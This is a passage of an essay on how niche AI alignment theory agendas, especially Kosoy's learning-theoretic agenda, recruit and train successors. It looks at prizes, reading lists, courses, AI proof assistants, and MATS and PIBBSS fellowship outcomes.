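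Paying only the winner also puts most of the risk on the entrant. Suppose somebody needs six months to learn the theory and prove something, and has a one in five chance of winning. Their expected payment is $10,000, or about $1,700 a month, but they will most likely get nothing. An academic could reduce this risk by also publishing the work, because ALTER accepted work that had appeared in a journal or at a conference, but would still need a reason to spend six months on this theory.

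### A prize for results across the whole field

The low expected payment can't fully explain the single entry, because a less generous prize had attracted many more entries. The AI Alignment Prize was open to work on alignment in general and rewarded results and ideas. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported over 40 entries to the first round in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. They had promised $5,000 but raised the total to $15,000 and divided it among six winners. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev received entries from 12 participants and paid two of them.

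| Prize | Open for | Money | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | 8 weeks | $5,000 planned, $15,000 paid | Over 40 entries |
| AI Alignment Prize, third round (2018) | 11 weeks | $10,000 paid | 12 participants |
| ALTER prize (2022–23) | Just over a year | $50,000 offered, nothing paid | 1 entry |
| Infra-Bayes contest (2023) | 5 weeks | $1,480 pledged, $1,110 paid | Number of entries not stated |

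ALTER offered ten times as much money as the first round of the AI Alignment Prize had promised and kept its prize open about six times as long, but it got one entry, while the first round got forty. The most likely reason is that the older prize was broader. People already thinking about alignment could write up their own ideas, whereas ALTER's entrants had to learn difficult mathematics and then work on problems from somebody else's list. One reader of ALTER's announcement regretted being "far from good enough" to contribute anything meaningful. If few people are both able and willing to enter, doubling the prize won't help much, but paying people while they learn might.

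Kosoy won first prize, $7,500, in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for the essay that set out the LTA, and she is still working on that agenda. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, and liked that it explained her choice of problems concretely enough for others to disagree productively. But Kosoy had founded the agenda before she won, so the prize can't have recruited her to it. The money may have helped her continue, though it would not have supported her for long.

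Some people in the field came to doubt prizes for this reason. In a forum discussion, one writer described solving a problem after about five hours of thought, partly on a flight, then spending three hours formalising the solution and five making it look nice. Another user had similarly started by thinking about alignment in spare time for fun. From these and other accounts, that user concluded that money would probably be better spent on getting more people started than on a prize for the best work.

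## How far do textbooks and lecture courses take a student?

Unlike the prizes, a course teaches people the mathematics before asking them to use it. The LTA now has a reading list, a six-week online course and a set of recorded lectures by Kosoy. Someone who worked through all three would start with general mathematics and reach the agenda's own ideas only near the end.

The *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* gives an idea of how much there is to learn first. It starts with subjects such as computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and category theory. It then covers machine learning theory, including "bandits" (problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs), followed by research papers on reinforcement learning. Kosoy lists 20 individual chapters, larger parts of three books, and several other books without naming chapters. If a chapter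 takes ten hours (a guess), the 20 chapters alone take 200 hours. None of the textbooks is about the LTA itself, whereas newcomers to SLT can start from Watanabe's books. Kosoy admitted that she hadn't read every entry cover to cover and that better sources might exist, but she still uses the list with her MATS fellows.

The online course covered an early part of this material. Gergely Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, taught it in March and April 2025 and organised it with Alex Flint. Szucs has a PhD in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for about two years. The weekly plan was a one-hour video lecture, an hour of discussion and a two-hour problem set, for about 24 hours over the whole course. The main subject was statistical learning theory, the study of how much data a learner needs before its conclusions can be trusted. Students needed the mathematical skill of someone with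 a mathematics degree, but didn't need to know any advanced branch of the field.

Szucs and the other organiser set out to design a course that would teach people enough to answer all the questions Szucs had written for a workshop in summer 2024. They realised this would take much longer than six weeks, so they ran a six-week course as a trial. They built it around problem sets because, in their experience, solving problems was how people became able to use the material.

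Applicants had to submit solutions to two entry questions, one fairly easy and one hard, about processes with hidden states, where an observer sees only a stream of observations. One definition required that "for any" two distinct states, no stream of observations is compatible with both. An applicant asked whether this meant some pair of states or every pair, and Szucs answered every pair. If the condition holds for every pair, someone who saw the whole stream could work out which state the process started in, but they might not be able to if it holds for only one pair. Noticing this kind of ambiguity is a large part of what the organisers meant by dexterity.

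Kosoy's own lectures build on this background and cover the agenda itself, except for infra-Bayesian physicalism. She gave them to her MATS fellows in the winter 2024 cohort, and in October 2025 she released the recordings, with notes and homework, for people who want to do research on the LTA and need to catch up. She suggested that anyone who felt ready for research apply to her stream at PIBBSS, so she seems to see the course as preparation for mentoring rather than a replacement for it.

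### An exercise and an open problem

Szucs's course set out to teach probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, among other topics. A typical exercise is to work out how many examples a learner needs. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a setting that would suit such an exercise, in which a teacher wants to use last year's results to predict which students will pass the final exam. The teacher predicts that students whose average coursework grade is above a threshold will pass and the rest will fail.

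Suppose grades are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible thresholds, and suppose one of them is always right. The teacher picks any threshold that fits all of last year's students. How many students must last year's class have for the teacher to be 99 percent sure that this threshold will be wrong about at most 5 percent of future students?

A threshold is bad here if it is wrong about more than 5 percent of students. A bad threshold has less than a 0.95 chance of being right about one randomly chosen student, and less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of being right about n of them. There are at most 101 bad thresholds, so the chance that any of them is right about all n students is less than 101 × 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 1 percent once n reaches 180.

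If the teacher instead sets a separate threshold for each of five assignments, there are 101⁵ possible rules, or more than 10 billion, but the same calculation gives a sample of only 540 students. That is three times as many students for about 100 million times as many rules, because the sample grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

The assumption that one of the rules is always right fails for an agent in the real world. The teacher in the exercise can drop it by using a somewhat larger sample. The rule that did best last year will then probably be close to the best available, even if every rule makes mistakes. This works because the students are independent of one another and their results don't depend on what the teacher predicts. Neither condition holds for an agent. Its actions change what it sees next, and it can't undo some of them.

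Suppose an agent has two levers but doesn't know which is which. One pays a dollar for every day the agent uses it, and the other pays nothing and permanently jams the machine. Whichever lever the agent pulls first could be the one that jams the machine, and no later data can undo that. A student can prove in a few lines that no agent does well in both cases. Choosing a reasonable standard for the agent is much harder, because no agent can meet one that demands near-perfect results, and a weak one might allow the agent never to touch either lever. Irreversible mistakes were among the eight topics for the ALTER prize.

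Szucs has worked on the more basic problem of what an agent's goals refer to. A standard way to judge an action is to list the possible worlds, give each one a probability p and a loss L, and add up p × L. In quantum mechanics, physicists can calculate the probabilities from the theory. But Yegreg pointed out in a forum discussion that an agent inside the universe has to construct both the list of worlds and the ontology, meaning the kinds of things its descriptions refer to. Changing either one can change the total. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to define losses that keep their meaning across ontologies, by basing them on which computations the universe is running. Applying the formula takes only multiplication and addition, but the research is to decide what L should be a function of, and a teacher can't mark a student's answer to that as they would mark a calculation.

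Kosoy has published lists of open problems for the LTA. Given those lists, it seems too pessimistic to doubt, as one commenter on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* did, that you can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". However, the exercises don't give students practice in judging whether a proposed definition is any good.

### What happened to the students?

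The organisers of the 2025 course said they had received a promising number of applications but gave no figure. Nobody has published how many people enrolled or finished, or whether any of them went on to a fellowship or a paper. The organisers probably know some of this, because their planned refunds depended on attendance and completion. They intended to charge each student $200, return $25 for every week attended and return the last $50 on completion.

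Students who did finish had few places to go next. Szucs had said that Kosoy was considering a summer mentorship programme, where students could have gone deeper into the topics. Kosoy later added a note to *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship* saying that the programme would not happen that year for lack of funding, and directed people to PIBBSS. The course hasn't run again either. If it produced no researchers, the lack of a next step may be more of a reason than the lectures.

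We know more about the people Kosoy mentored. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, she reported that one fellow from her winter 2022 cohort had taken a long-term position working on the LTA. Szucs, who taught the agenda's only live online course, also learned the agenda largely through direct contact rather than a course, in a MATS research sprint and then two years of working with Kosoy.

A course can be useful even if it produces no researchers. *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course* describes a University of Illinois course on the mathematics of machine learning, with about 40 recorded lectures, homework, exams and small programming projects. The writer took it in summer 2023 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. They thought that whether someone enjoys the kind of thinking mathematics classes require is some indication of whether theoretical alignment research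 would suit them. Someone who finds out after 24 hours of learning theory that they hate it has saved several months of their own time and perhaps a mentor's.

### Iliad's month-long course

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a much bigger course in London. According to *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, students attend five days a week for four weeks, spend about 130 hours learning, and get $5,000 towards travel and housing. The first cohort, in April 2026, had 16 people from 40 applicants. Someone asked whether calculus, probability and some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would be enough, and Iliad replied that a person with that background would probably have got into that cohort. The Intensive therefore takes people at an earlier stage than Kosoy's MATS stream, which looks for people who have already proved difficult original theorems.

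The course is also much broader than Szucs's. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* gives most topics, including SLT, a single day. One day covers both statistical learning theory and Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to weigh all computable hypotheses. Students spend part of another day on AIXI, working through exercises that lead to a proof that it can learn to perform well in any environment where learning is possible. The day on agent foundations covers at least five lines of research, from self-modifying agents to decision theory. None of the module descriptions mentions infra-Bayesianism. After a month like this, a student could sensibly choose an agenda to work on, but would still need to work through most of Kosoy's reading list.

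Turning a young field into course material also risks teaching disputed claims as settled ones. Iliad teaches in its materials that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Iliad concludes that any agent which reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks outcomes. A commenter who had written a critique of this argument was surprised that the materials included it without mentioning the dispute, and noted that Kosoy had also called this version weak. Students of alignment theory need to know who disagrees with their course material, because they can't trust it as much as probability students can trust a textbook.

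Iliad reports that participants liked the course and would recommend it, though the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. It published this feedback in May 2026, soon after the first cohort finished, and doesn't report what participants did afterwards. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* lists Intensives in August, September, October and November, as well as those in April and June. If each takes 16 people, about 96 will have attended by the end of the year. That should be enough to see what alumni go on to do and to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A small mentored stream has too few participants for that comparison.

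Iliad doesn't seem to expect students to produce research during its Intensive course. *Announcement Iliad Intensive Iliad Fellowship* describes the Intensive as taught coursework and puts mentored research in a separate three-month fellowship, to give fellows enough time to produce something substantial. Iliad also hopes to start new research efforts like Timaeus, and these might well draw talented students away from existing agendas.

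The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, already includes Iliad's curriculum in its suggested readings. Students' grades come from a final project, and the course sets aside two weeks for presentations. A project is closer to research than a problem set is, because the student may have to choose the question. If the Academy publishes the projects, they will be better evidence of what a course can do than a list of the theorems it covered.

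### AI systems as tutors and provers

A student who gets stuck on a proof can now ask an AI instead of waiting for the weekly discussion. The learning theorists Kearns (who co-wrote one of the textbooks on Kosoy's list) and Roth reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools can develop and write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. Since then, AI has solved major open problems in many fields of mathematics. It can easily do the exercise about exam thresholds, so an organiser who set the 2025 entry questions today would learn much less about the applicants.

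Appel also filled in proof sketches when working on the first infra-Bayesian posts. A founder who can give this job to a model has less need for a junior colleague, who then loses a chance to learn the theory by helping to develop it. But a student with no access to the founder can now use a model to fill the gaps in an old post within minutes.

Theoretical alignment researchers who use AI models have had mixed results. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 forum discussion, one researcher said that a colleague tried to hand something to a model at least once a day. The models were best at finding known facts, and could occasionally combine a few into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything novel, they were almost always useless and strung together relevant-sounding words. Most of this experience came from models older than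 Claude Fable, and the researcher was still testing the newer ones. The assessment now looks out of date for proving theorems, but it may still be more accurate for the other half of the work, finding definitions worth proving theorems about.

*What comes with cheap math?*, from mid-2026, is a more detailed account. The writer and a collaborator, Anson Berns, spent two months using AI to study when one logical inductor should trust another. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The two talked weekly and exchanged their raw AI chats and summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

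The writer felt that this AI model had passed a tipping point because they could now keep making progress, but couldn't say with confidence that the work had gone faster than it would have without AI. Several times, they found a big gap between what the model had described in English and what it had verified. They then spent weeks going back over the results and writing them out by hand to understand them, and had at least two more weeks to go. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions describe anything real. The writer also observed that an impressive mathematical model is now weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought carefully.

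For the same reason, a founder can't tell from a correct theorem whether a student understands infra-Bayesianism. The founder would learn more by asking why the student chose the theorem's assumptions, what happens without them and what the student would try to prove next. That takes a conversation, so AI tutors save the founder less time than one might expect.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (September 2026), makes a similar argument about mathematics in general. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goals of understanding and insight. They often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills, and years of training have traditionally also taught people to formulate new questions. If a model gives the answer, the student may get the result without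 the training. A doctoral student at Brown University told the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that beginners need to struggle with exercises and that AI is too strong a temptation. A student who takes the one solution a model offers can also miss other ways of looking at the problem.

Others are more optimistic. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, thought this was the year when some of his interactions with language models became a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics, although the effect was still fairly small. Pixton is an experienced mathematician, so he can probably spot a bad explanation more easily than a beginner. The logical induction account is also by someone experienced, and Berns joined that project by coming to that person's office hours. None of these accounts is by a student who learned a theory from AI without a mentor and then did original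 work on it.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one of them to absorb fully. He wrote that it may "take a village" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. The LTA has so few researchers that it would need to train more before it could rely on this approach.

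## Do MATS and PIBBSS fellows become independent researchers?

Unlike the courses, a fellowship gives newcomers months of paid research time and regular conversations with someone who already works on the agenda. For its cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. The stipend is 17 times what Matolcsi won for explaining infra-Bayesianism. But neither MATS nor PIBBSS is meant to sustain a particular agenda.

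### From application to final project

MATS has to accept a mentor before anyone can apply to that mentor's stream. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied. They wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have 80 places. Twelve advisers scored the would-be mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

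For neglected areas, MATS paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them. According to its breakdown, only one of the twelve advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents, which includes the LTA. That adviser's opinion may therefore have counted for a lot when a theorist applied.

In 2023, MATS acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors. It thought that projects frequently tested against reality often had the highest expected value, and it supported speculative agendas mainly for their "exploration value", the chance that one would lead to a new approach to the problem. A niche agenda could therefore lose its stream even if its founder teaches well.

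Applicants then go through three stages. They first send in a general application and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance choose streams and answer questions from each one. Finally, mentors interview or test the applicants they like and rank them, and MATS makes offers using both sides' rankings. In winter 2023–24, 15 percent of 429 applicants got in, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. The previous summer, one mentor found nobody good enough and took no fellows. If a mentor who takes no fellows is the only one working on an agenda, that cohort produces no candidates to succeed them.

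The autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact by chat. MATS research managers meet most fellows weekly to help them plan and get unstuck. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 percent of recent applicants got one.

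The extension matters most for theorists. Ten weeks of full-time work is 400 hours, and the textbook chapters on Kosoy's reading list could take half of that. MATS says that theory usually takes longer than experiments to produce results, and it expects many theory fellows to keep refining their work after the programme.

### What the mentor supplies

In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for about two hours a week, or 20 hours over the programme. That is enough time to catch a bad idea early, but not much for passing on the tacit knowledge a founder has built up over years. One fellow from summer 2023 attributed more than 90 percent of the programme's effect to talking with the mentor, who noticed slight misconceptions in the fellow's thinking. Another attributed only 10 percent to the mentor.

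Mentors in the autumn 2026 theory track offered fellows different amounts of contact. Abram Demski, who advertised the infra-Bayesianism job in 2022, planned an hour a week alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, fellows work in the office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Richard Ngo, whose stream studies how groups of agents model, threaten and merge with each other, comes in about two days a week and is free to talk then.

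MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and found that the less useful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. This is a problem for small agendas, whose founders have little time to spare.

In the survey, 82 percent of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. A fellow who studies infra-Bayesianism has fewer peers to ask for help than one who studies the inside of neural networks. They can ask the other fellows in their stream, but the median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with only two others.

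Mentoring also takes time away from the agenda in the short run. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of mentors thought that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. Far fewer of them than expected reported that MATS had advanced their particular agenda. MATS attributed this mostly to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks. The most common benefits were helping new researchers and gaining experience as a mentor. A founder who wants theorems by the end of the programme may be better off proving them alone, so whether a stream is worth running depends on what the fellows do afterwards.

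### Who chooses the research problem?

Some streams give fellows practice in choosing a problem and some don't. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

The autumn 2026 streams varied similarly in how much choice they gave fellows over their projects. Anthropic's mentors pitched projects in the first week, and fellows tried some out before submitting their preferences. A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. In one of the biosecurity streams, fellows could propose an idea the mentor had never considered, subject to the mentor's agreement. Among the theorists, Demski planned to discuss his research and the fellows' interests, then settle on a topic by the second week. ARC takes fellows'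 preferences into account but fits the project to its own research goals.

An assigned project can still be a good way to learn, since a beginner who picks their own problem may spend ten weeks finding out that it was hopeless. But a founder learns less about whether a fellow could run the agenda alone from a paper on an assigned problem than from one on a problem the fellow chose.

MATS has tried to measure fellows' judgment directly, which it calls "research taste". In summer 2023, mentors rated each fellow's taste out of 10, where 7 meant the fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. The average was 7.1. Fellows in the winter cohort rated themselves on a stricter scale, where the same description corresponded to 8, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points during the programme. Their mentors rated them 7.2 on average at the halfway point.

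So mentors apparently thought the typical fellow was close to being able to work independently. This is encouraging, but mentors apply different standards, and they were judging people they had chosen themselves. We also can't tell from an average how many fellows were judged able to do so. It is probably easier to find a fruitful direction in a field with many published experiments than in the LTA, where the next step may be a definition that nobody has thought of.

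The winter mentors also predicted what 56 of their fellows could achieve within a year if they wanted to:

| Outcome | Fellows | Share of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 | 77% |
| Job offer from an AI company's safety team | 23 | 41% |
| Founding a new AI safety research organisation | 9 | 16% |

A first author may still be working on the mentor's problem, and a safety team usually hires people for its own projects. The nine potential founders are the most likely to become independent, but founders often want to pursue a new idea.

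Grants provide some outside evidence of fellows' independence. The Long-Term Future Fund gave grants to 30 of the 42 winter fellows who applied for money to continue their work. These grants are weaker evidence than most, because they funded an extension with the same mentor, and MATS had designed its research plan assignment around the fund's application form.

### Where the alumni went

MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) had 72 respondents, or 46 percent of those alumni. Of the respondents, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is misaligned), and another 29 percent were "conducting alignment research independently". These two groups make up the 78 percent that MATS reported as working on alignment.

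Of the 72 respondents, 56 (78 percent) were working on alignment. The 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the 85 who didn't respond were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were. People who have left a field are usually less keen to answer surveys about it, so 78 percent may be a little high.

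The later official figures are similar, though they don't come with a method:

| Figure from | Alumni covered | Working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | First four programmes | 78% of respondents |
| 2025 | Finished before 2025 | 80% |
| November 2026 | Finished before 2026 | 75% |

MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, since this information is usually public. If MATS used that research for the 80 percent figure, non-response was probably not a serious problem. The newest figure adds people who finished in 2025, some of whom may not have found a job yet, so the fall to 75 percent doesn't have to mean that older alumni are leaving.

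These figures are good evidence that most people who do MATS stay in AI safety for at least a few years. They are much weaker evidence about how many become independent researchers, because some of the 29 percent who worked "independently" may have been finishing projects their mentors chose, and some of the people with jobs may have been choosing their own problems.

During or since MATS, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, but MATS doesn't report how many published without their mentor or on a problem they had chosen. A few alumni described their work in enough detail to guess whether they were becoming independent. One was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project, which sounds like the start of independent research. Another had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with a mentor for almost two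 years, and may be a future successor or a collaborator who would stop if the mentor did.

Some alumni don't fit neatly into the survey's categories. One was a postdoc who worked on other subjects but still thought about alignment in their spare time. According to MATS, another was one of three alumni who had chosen the category for making AI more capable, but described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

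It is hard to tell how much MATS contributed to its alumni's research. Among the alumni who had published, 78 percent thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people chose it. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done otherwise, 24 percent expected to do alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent with one. For these people, the fellowship may have improved or sped up a career that had already begun. The theory track also lists research independence as an essential trait in applicants, so its fellows may already have been independent when they joined.

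MATS's later alumni survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, adds little to the official figures. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to take part, and the analysis of the survey, published on a website separate from the programme's own, contradicts itself. Its summary gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 percent or more, but its table gives 83 to 100 percent for every cohort. For one cohort with 11 respondents, the table shows 100 percent at safety organisations and 91 percent at frontier labs, so either the categories overlap almost completely or there is a mistake. According to the summary, alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but skills top the list of answers, with 32 mentions.

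MATS is still organising its records. In its *Impact Analyst* job advert, it looks for someone to decide what outcome data to collect, clean it and consolidate the historical data. Founders of small agendas would benefit if the new analyst also asked alumni which agenda they work on now and who chose their current problem. The timing of these questions matters too. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension. Fellows can find a job in that time, but they can rarely take over a mathematical theory.

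### How 80 percent can stay without producing a successor

Few fellows work on anything like the LTA. In summer 2023, about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. In winter 2023–24, 52 percent of final presentations featured interpretability research. MATS now says its largest track is the empirical one, for people who run machine learning experiments.

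Theory has a small share of the newest cohort too. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 56 streams for winter 2027. Six of them, or about 11 percent, are in the theory track, and all of those except ARC's and Ngo's are also in the empirical track. Neither Kosoy nor Demski has a stream on the list. In autumn 2026, the theory track had eight streams, but only Demski's was described as agent foundations. Others covered the moral status of AI systems, the mathematics of deep learning and ways for an AI to prove that its answers are correct. Theory's share of fellows may differ from its share of streams, because some mentors take more people than others.

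Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people a year, two of whom work on one founder's niche agenda. After three years it has 300 alumni, including six who worked on that agenda. If 240 of the 300 work in AI safety, the fellowship could still report a figure of 80 percent even if all six had left the field.

Suppose these six have the same 80 percent chance of staying in the field as everyone else. Suppose also that a quarter of those who stay are still working on the founder's agenda two years later, and that 30 percent of that group have become independent. The last two rates are guesses. Each fellow then has a 6 percent chance of becoming a successor (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.06), and the chance that none of the six becomes one is 0.94⁶, or about 69 percent.

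Keeping more fellows in AI safety would hardly reduce the chance of having no successor. That chance would fall only to 63 percent if every fellow in the niche stream stayed in the field, but to 46 percent if the share staying with the agenda doubled from a quarter to a half. So a founder who wants a successor should worry more about why fellows leave the agenda than about whether they leave AI safety.

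At the original rates, the founder would need to mentor about 17 fellows for each successor. At two hours a week for ten weeks each, that is 340 hours of mentoring, close to the 300 hours assumed earlier for writing one good explainer. The stipends would cost about $326,000 at the current rate. The time and money both seem reasonable for a successor, but at two fellows a year the process would take more than eight years, and the founder might stop before then.

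The example also assumes that the six careers are independent of one another, but all the fellows in a stream may depend on the same grant or research group. If the founder can't raise money for a permanent post, all of them may have to find other work.

The availability of jobs probably explains much of the movement between agendas. MATS fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently get funding and more mentoring after the program to finish their projects, and often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. For someone who wants to keep working on infra-Bayesianism, the options are Kosoy's small group, an academic post if a university will support the subject, or grants. One MATS alumnus, writing about the value of the connections they made there, called life as an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

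Employers can also change direction. Peter Barnett, a MATS alumnus, worked on agent foundations at MIRI and then moved to its technical governance team. Thomas Larsen wrote an introduction to infra-Bayesianism in 2022, and by early 2024 he was making grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, where he explained the fund's decisions to MATS fellows. Both stayed in the field, but their new jobs didn't involve proving theorems about agents.

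### Continuing an agenda or starting a new one

The best evidence that MATS alumni become independent is the organisations they have started. MATS reported in 2025 that about 10 percent of those who finished before that year had co-founded an active AI safety or security start-up. One example is Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. A respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Apollo now has two streams of its own in the winter 2027 programme. Lisa Thiergart, another alumna, co-mentors a stream on securing the computers that run AI. By the tests used here, people who set a direction and train others in it are clearly independent.

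But most of these people didn't take over an agenda from a founder. Even when they kept some of their mentor's methods, they usually set up something with its own goals. Timaeus, another of the start-ups, is closer to being a successor because it took up an existing mathematical theory.

MATS also lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni founded. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, did some of its early research as a PIBBSS affiliate, a longer position than the summer fellowship. Paul Riechers, a physicist, was a MATS fellow for part of that time. They found that the internal activity of a neural network trained to predict the next word represents uncertainty about the hidden state of whatever is producing the text. They used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much of a process's past an observer needs to predict its future. They now mentor fellows at MATS and look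 for people who will lead a project of their choice.

This is the kind of result PIBBSS hopes for when it recruits people from other sciences. Shai and Riechers already had years of research experience, and they brought a theory that few people in alignment knew. One successful pair doesn't give us a success rate for PIBBSS fellows, but it suggests why such a programme might produce independent researchers more easily than successors. An experienced scientist has already learned to choose problems, and has more to gain from applying a familiar theory than from spending a year learning someone else's. PIBBSS has also hosted a stream on an existing agenda, Kosoy's. Earlier training still helps a fellow in such a stream, but the new mathematics is as hard there as anywhere else.

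Refine went further in trying to produce new agendas. Adam Shimi, who had written the first guide to infra-Bayesianism, ran this incubator in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He wanted participants to develop approaches to alignment that differed from existing ones, so the program wasn't meant to produce successors to established founders. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, a small group built around Leake's own mathematical proposal for alignment. Leake is clearly independent, but the field gained another niche agenda that depended heavily on its founder.

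Starting an agenda and continuing one also take somewhat different skills. A founder can choose definitions that suit them and leave out whatever they don't find useful, while a successor has to understand someone else's choices well enough to know which ones can change. MATS mostly places people it calls "Iterators", who are good at improving on existing work through quick experiments. It thinks the share of strong "Connectors", who link theory with new lines of experiment, has fallen as the programme has taken on more empirical mentors, though their number has generally grown as the programme has. An Iterator would suit an agenda with a lab to run, but the LTA needs people who can work for months without an experiment to check whether they are right.

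For that kind of agenda, a small programme that takes only theorists may fit better. Dovetail, a research group run by Alex Altair, has held a fellowship devoted to agent foundations. Every other fellow in such a programme could read a proof, which partly makes up for the lack of peers a theorist would have in a large programme. But a programme this small can disappear if one organiser stops or one grant ends. MATS would survive the loss of any single mentor, and a founder can return with a new stream a year or two later, provided the advisers and funders still like the agenda.

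## What became of the people mentored in the learning-theoretic agenda?

Kosoy has mentored too few fellows for survey percentages to mean much, but we can follow some of them individually. She mentored groups in the MATS cohorts of winter 2022–23 and winter 2023–24, and became a mentor at PIBBSS for summer 2026. None of the fellows whose work is public has clearly become a successor. One stayed with the agenda for about two years and may still be working on it. Another learned the theory well and concluded that it had serious problems.

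### The standard project

In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) described the usual project for a summer programme she was planning. Fellows would choose a topic from her list and work on it alone or in a group. They would normally take an existing LTA idea and explain it more fully or rigorously than anyone had in print. Some might also prove basic results needed for later research. Kosoy expected these projects to be about as complex as earlier ones by her MATS fellows, and linked to five of those.

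One topic on the list was "metacognitive agents", an extension of reinforcement learning theory that Kosoy hopes will explain how agents reason about their own thinking and deal with irreversible mistakes. A fellow who picked it would start from some of Kosoy's forum comments and try to turn them into definitions and proofs.

Properly writing up one of the founder's ideas seems a good use of a fellow's summer, since it helps the founder and is a task the fellow can finish. The fellow also needs a mentor for it. Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that reinforcement learning researchers had not studied nonrealizability much, so a fellow who gets stuck has few outside papers to consult.

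However, the people Kosoy looks for have often done harder work already. Her typical applicant is a PhD student or postdoc who has proved original theorems and preferably has a publication or preprint. In the project, they develop somebody else's idea, a role somewhere between explainer and contributor. That is a sensible first assignment in unfamiliar mathematics, but to show independence they would need a second project of their own choosing, and a three-month programme ends before they can start one.

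### Szucs on quantum mechanics

Gergely Szucs went well beyond a first assignment. LessWrong's topic page lists Szucs's seven-minute post on quantum logic from the MATS research sprint in February 2023. Szucs then coauthored a post on infra-Bayesian logic, one of the topics Kosoy had chosen for the ALTER prize. A year after the quantum logic post, Szucs published *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 43-minute read.

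The long post is about how an agent should make decisions if quantum mechanics is true. The theory gives each possible world an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability. In a comment under the post, Yegreg (Szucs's forum name) explained that the most obvious infra-Bayesian approach fails because it ignores the amplitudes. In that approach, the agent treats the possible worlds as a set and judges each action by the worst world in that set.

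Suppose a machine does something useful in almost every world but causes a loss of 100 in one world with an amplitude of 0.001. That world has a probability of 0.001², or one in a million, so it adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss. An agent that considered only the worst world would act as if the loss of 100 were certain and never switch the machine on.

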